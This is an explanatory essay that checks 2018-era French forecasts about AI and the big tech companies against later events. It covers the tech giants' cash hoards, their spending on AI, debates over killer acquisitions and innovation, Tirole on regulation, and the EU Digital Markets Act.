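Soudoplatoff was right about access. By September 2026 more than half of French people used AI regularly, though it worried them, according to Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations found that nearly four-fifths involved practical guidance, information or writing. Much of this is advice that people would once have paid for or gone without. But a Sénat report from the 2025–26 session found that companies struggle to master AI and are unevenly prepared for it.

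He was wrong about the kind of AI that would do this. He expected it to work only where people could reduce the context to mathematics, as in the game of go, and to depend on carefully labelled data. Today's chatbots learned mostly from ordinary, unlabelled text, and they can draft a letter or discuss a novel.

His forecast for the professions has not come true so far. A large Danish study in 2025 found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Stanford economists, using American payroll records, found a relative fall of more than a tenth in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, but not among their older colleagues. If AI caused this, which economists dispute, it has hurt beginners first, whereas Soudoplatoff expected it to hurt every expert below the very top. He could still be proved right, since he gave no date.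 Journal du Net's *L'impact financier et économique de l'IA inquiète désormais croissante en haut lieu* (2026) reports that technology bosses, central bankers and Nobel-winning economists increasingly fear that AI will cause a major economic crisis, though a few disagree.

Ma's claim that China was overtaking the United States in AI has proved wrong. At the end of 2026, the strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Ma seems to have dropped the claim, since *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty* (Ma, 2024) calls the United States a world leader in AI innovation.

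The gap is still smaller than many Americans had assumed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025) reported that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a chatbot that year that matched top American systems at an apparent fraction of the cost. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, so it was not one of the champions Ma described, though Alibaba's models are also among China's best.

China's main handicap is hardware, a weakness Fabre identified in 2018. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* treats hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. According to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, the Chinese government gives its heaviest support to semiconductors, partly because of American export controls. Soudoplatoff thought China's great strength was the data from its 751 million internet users. Data still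 matters, but it has not made up for the shortage of advanced chips.

Ma's claims about applications are harder to judge. Official Chinese reports describe AI assistants as commonplace in industry, health care and education, but the researcher Pierre Sel told Polytechnique Insights that there are serious doubts about the quality of this adoption. Her reference to "internal problems" is too vague to test. Censorship could be one of them, since DG Trésor describes a regulator that approves language models case by case and a government torn between promoting the industry and controlling what it produces.

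There is little sign that the press or policymakers took up either note.

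## Since late 2018: technology giants, data and public policy

In November 2018 Fondapol published *Les géants du numérique*, a two-volume study by Paul-Adrien Hyppolite and Antoine Michon. Both belonged to the Corps des Mines, a small body of state engineers whose members often go on to run ministries and large companies. The first volume presents the American technology giants as financial magnates, and the second discusses whether they hold back innovation. *Large US digital firms* (Hyppolite and Michon, 2019), an article in the journal *Réalités industrielles*, condenses the financial argument and reuses the study's charts. The financial figures that follow come from this article.

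### An unusual pile of cash

Hyppolite and Michon used company accounts and filings with the American stock market regulator to add up each company's cash and the securities it could easily sell. At the end of 2017, the ten richest American technology companies together held $782 billion, seven times as much as their Chinese counterparts and thirty times as much as their European ones. Apple held the most, and the ten also included older companies such as Cisco, Intel and IBM.

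The comparison groups are the ten largest oil companies and the "CAC 37", the companies in France's main share index excluding its three banks. The article gives the $782 billion figure, the growth rate of 16% a year and the ratios between the groups. The other dollar amounts in this table are approximations derived from those figures.

| | Ten US technology companies | Ten oil companies | CAC 37 |
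|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, end of 2000 | $60 billion | $35 billion | $90 billion |
| Cash, end of 2017 | $782 billion | $220 billion | $270 billion |
| Cash as a share of assets | 26% in 2000, 48% in 2017 | about 6% throughout | about 8% throughout |
| Average free cash flow per $100 of revenue | $21 | just over $4 | just over $4 |

So the technology companies went from 1.8 times the oil companies' cash to 3.5 times. The comparison slightly favors them because Hyppolite and Michon chose the technology companies that were richest at the end of the period. Someone choosing ten in 2000 would have included several that later shrank or disappeared, and could not have included Facebook, which did not exist yet. But the gap is too large for this selection to explain all of it.

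### What happens to $100 of revenue

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its running costs and investments. Suppose a technology company takes in $100, spends $70 on wages, suppliers and taxes, and puts $9 into buildings and machines. It has $21 left, which is what the ten companies averaged for every $100 of revenue between 2000 and 2017.

Hyppolite and Michon then calculate that, over the whole period, the companies spent 11% of the money on acquisitions, paid 46% to shareholders and saved 43%. At those rates, the company in the example would spend about $2.30 on acquisitions, pay its shareholders $9.70 and save $9. (The real percentages apply to a slightly different total, because the companies also borrowed.) If it did this every year while its revenue grew, its savings would build up quickly.

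They conclude that the giants were five times as profitable as the others. Strictly speaking, this compares free cash flow, not profit. An oil company that spends heavily on new wells has little free cash flow that year, even if the wells later pay off well. The distinction also matters for the debate on innovation, because companies count most research as a running cost, so the $21 is what remains after they have paid their engineers. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon spent more than $70 billion on research and development in 2017 and still had money to save.

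### Why they kept it

The usual explanation at the time was tax. Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed its companies' foreign profits only when they brought the money home. A company that had earned $100 in Ireland and paid $12.50 in tax there owed the United States another $22.50 when it brought the profit back. It was cheaper to leave the money abroad and borrow in the United States to pay shareholders. The ten companies kept 82% of their cash outside the country, at least on paper.

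Hyppolite and Michon think this explains only a small part of the cash. They point out that cash minus debt grew almost as fast as cash alone, by 15% a year instead of 16%. But they also put cash minus debt at $352 billion, which means debt offset 55% of the cash. Not all of this borrowing was done to avoid the tax, but the tax could explain much more of the cash than they think.

Their other explanations are about power and culture. The giants wanted to be able to make large acquisitions quickly. Many entrepreneurs saw dividends as a sign of middle age, and Microsoft reinforced that impression by paying them through almost ten years of stagnation. Founders often kept large stakes (Jeff Bezos had about 16% of Amazon), while the biggest outside shareholders were fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which rarely tell a company what to do. However, a few activist investors pressed Apple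 to pay out more, with some success.

### Are the giants "systemic"?

Hyppolite and Michon call the technology giants systemic because they are big lenders. Nearly 80% of the giants' cash was in bonds, about half issued by public bodies and half by companies, and the total was comparable to the assets of the world's ten largest private bond funds. Regulators usually call a bank systemic if its failure would bring down others. Such a bank owes money to depositors who can all ask for it back on the same day, and to other banks that may fail in turn. A technology company with no depositors and more cash than debt is in a very different position, and Hyppolite and Michon don't describe how one could set off a crisis.

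Hyppolite and Michon see two harms. Capital is tied up in unproductive uses, which slows growth, and the giants' demand for safe bonds lowers interest rates. A bond that pays $3 a year for ever yields 3% if it costs $100, but only 2.5% if buyers push the price up to $120. When rates are low, a central bank has less room to cut them in a recession. They add that the wider gap between safe and risky returns increases inequality.

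The two complaints partly conflict. If the giants' savings make borrowing cheaper, they are hardly depriving everyone else of capital. About 38% of the cash was in corporate bonds, so the giants had lent it to other companies, some of which presumably invested it. It is fair to reply, though, that a start-up gains nothing from cheap credit for governments and blue-chip companies.

The technology giants' cash probably had little effect on interest rates. They held about 36% of it, or $280 billion, in American government debt. That was about 2% of the nearly $15 trillion held by investors at the time, while the Federal Reserve alone held about $2.4 trillion. It is hard to see how such a small share could have shaped a decline in rates that began in the 1980s.

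### From saving to spending

Hyppolite and Michon expected the hoarding to continue unless something forced the giants to change. They considered antitrust cases, new taxes and data regulation, and noted that none of these had much affected share prices. Their prediction about the hoarding was mostly wrong, though they were right about the profits.

Apple had $285 billion in cash at the end of 2017, more than a third of the total. Weeks after the tax reform, it announced that it would reduce its cash to the level of its debt over time. By mid-2025 it had about $130 billion left, after huge share buybacks. This suggests that tax had mattered quite a lot. The distaste for dividends also faded, and Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, began paying them in 2024.

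Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, nearly as much as the ten companies' entire cash net of debt in 2017. According to Contretemps' *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*, the writer Evgeny Morozov cites the planned spending as evidence that the giants compete fiercely instead of living off tribute. In early 2026, the same four companies announced plans to spend a combined $600 billion or more that year.

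In the example above, a company that raises its investment from $9 to $30 per $100 of revenue has no free cash flow left. Meta invested more than a third of its revenue in 2025 and borrowed $30 billion in a single bond sale that October. Oracle, another of the ten, now has far more debt than cash.

This makes the question in the article's title more pressing than it was in 2019, for nearly the opposite reason. Technology giants that owe money can spread losses in ways that giants holding large amounts of government bonds cannot. Lenders, chip makers and data centre builders all depend on a few companies' bets on AI paying off. In October 2025, the Bank of England warned of a growing risk that the value of AI companies would fall sharply.

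### Does dominance slow innovation?

The technology giants' cash reserves are weak evidence that they hold back innovation, especially now that they are spending the money. The better arguments concern how dominant companies affect everyone else.

Acquisitions are the most familiar worry. Suppose a giant earns $100 million a year from a service, and competition from a start-up would cut that to $50 million while earning the start-up $30 million. The giant would pay up to $50 million a year to buy the start-up and avoid competing with it, and the start-up would accept anything above $30 million. At $40 million, both are better off, but customers lose the lower prices that competition would have brought. The giant may then drop the start-up's product if it would mainly take customers from its own. Economists call this a *killer acquisition*, and Hyppolite and Michon mention that regulators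 had begun to worry about it.

The term comes from research on American drug companies, where Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimated that 5–7% of acquisitions were of this kind. It fits the most famous digital cases badly, because Instagram and WhatsApp both grew enormously after Facebook bought them. If there was harm, it was that neither became an independent rival. The American government tried to undo both purchases, but a judge rejected its case in November 2025, finding that Meta had no monopoly now that TikTok and YouTube competed with it for people's time. The prospect of a sale is also one reason investors fund start-ups.

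In *How Big Tech Is Killing Innovation*, Lemley and Wansley argue that incumbents have learned to co-opt start-ups before they become a threat. Their examples are DeepMind, which Google bought, and OpenAI, which raised $13 billion, mostly from Microsoft. A giant may not need to buy the company, because researchers who can build leading AI systems are scarce and it can hire them instead. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Inflection continued to exist but was no longer a serious competitor.

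Data may also protect incumbents. More users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. In *Plateformes numériques*, a note for the French government's council of economic advisers, Bourreau and Perrot discuss remedies including data *portability*, the right to take one's data to another service. Portability probably works better for a music library than for a search engine, because a challenger would need millions of people to transfer their search history, and few will bother. An American court chose a more direct remedy in September 2025, when it ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

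On the other side, *We should embrace Big Tech innovation*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, cites the economist Cento Veljanovski, who argues that even the largest digital companies innovate constantly to stay ahead of potential competitors. Their research budgets support this, as does the example of DeepMind, which lost money for years under Google's ownership before two of its researchers won a share of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A start-up that depended on repeated funding rounds might not have got that far.

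Contributors to Oxford Law Blogs reply that dominance reduces the variety of innovation, even where the giants themselves innovate a great deal. They also admit that nobody can observe what technology a more open market would have produced. This is the main reason the dispute continues. Economists can count patents, research spending and acquisitions, but not the products that nobody tried to build because investors thought Google would copy them.

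The history of chatbots supports both camps. In 2017 Google researchers, funded by search profits, invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Google was slow to turn it into a product for the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. All eight inventors eventually left Google, most of them to found or join start-ups. A dominant company, it seems, can be very good at funding research and still be reluctant to sell something that might hurt its main business.

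At the end of 2026, two of the three companies with the strongest public models are newcomers, OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021). This is the best evidence so far for Schwerer's 2016 view that leaders remain open to challenge. But the newcomers are not fully independent. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Lemley and Wansley were right that the giants would buy stakes in their challengers, but both companies still compete with them, and Microsoft has listed OpenAI among its competitors since 2024.

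### Tirole on regulation

In their article, Hyppolite and Michon ask politicians and experts to take an interest in the hoarding but propose no remedy. Jean Tirole, the Toulouse economist who won the 2014 Nobel prize, has worked on remedies for much longer. In *Competition and the industrial challenge for the digital age*, he rejects the idea that governments must choose between laissez-faire and populist intervention. He reviews the popular proposals, including breaking up the giants, regulating them like public utilities, enforcing competition law more strictly, and subsidising European or national efforts in data and AI.

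Tirole has long been sceptical of the first two. A regulator can set a water company's price by estimating its costs and adding a reasonable profit. But a search engine operates worldwide, no global regulator can examine its accounts, and its profits also have to compensate investors for the search engines that failed. A break-up works best when officials can identify a stable bottleneck. When the United States split up the telephone company AT&T in 1984, officials could separate local lines, which had no competition, from long-distance calls, which did. In digital markets, the bottleneck may move before the legal process is complete.

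He sees more promise in competition policy that adapts faster, with authorities and companies discussing rules as markets develop. Acquisitions are hard to judge because when a technology giant buys a two-year-old company, nobody can prove that the smaller company would have become a rival. The result therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Tirole and the engineers Hyppolite and Michon agree that the giants' power deserves attention. Hyppolite and Michon measure how much the giants have, while Tirole cares less about size than about whether a better rival can enter the market. Tirole's question is more useful for a regulator, because a very rich company can operate in a market that others can enter, and a fairly small one can keep rivals out of its market completely.

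### The European rules, and who influenced them

The European Union has gone further than either proposed. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA), in force for the largest platforms since March 2024, adds fixed duties to ordinary competition law. Under competition law, the Commission must define a market, then prove that a company dominates it and has abused that position. Under the DMA, a company generally becomes a "gatekeeper" if it has a European turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It must then follow a list of rules, such as not ranking its own products above those of others and letting users move their data. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

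The first fines, in April 2025, were much smaller: €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. The act is also weak on acquisitions. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about the digital companies they buy, but the act lets it ban such purchases only temporarily, and only after a gatekeeper has systematically broken the rules. French politicians are not sure that Europe has done enough. In May 2026, Sophie-Laurence Roy, vice-president of the inquiry into digital dependence, said at the Assemblée nationale that the dominance of the American giants had come up often in almost two months of hearings.

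In 2019, France also introduced a 3% tax on the French revenue of large digital companies. Schwerer's proposed tax on the use of platforms in France has a similar aim, but would be based on clicks or data instead of revenue.

French parliamentary reports share much of the analysis in Fondapol's papers. An Assemblée nationale report on platforms finds that merger control misses some of their acquisitions. A Sénat report on a bill to regulate platforms attributes consumer lock-in to network effects, economies of scale and mass data collection. The senators describe this diagnosis as well known and repeated in report after report, in France and beyond, so the shared analysis is very weak evidence of who influenced whom.

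By contrast, David and Lenne's *Rapport d'information sur les géants du numérique* (2021), written for the foreign affairs committee, treats digital technology as a geopolitical issue. The Sénat inquiry into digital sovereignty likewise examines the giants' complicated relations with the American state and the American laws that reach data held abroad. These concerns are closer to Gueham's in 2017 than to Hyppolite and Michon's, since large holdings of Treasury bonds do not obviously threaten French sovereignty.

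Neither the DMA nor the French tax addresses the technology giants' cash. The clearest trace of the 2018 study is the article itself, which *Réalités industrielles* published in a special issue on finance. The translation centre of the economy and finance ministries produced the English version. This shows some official interest, though the journal belongs to the *Annales des Mines*, the authors' own professional world.
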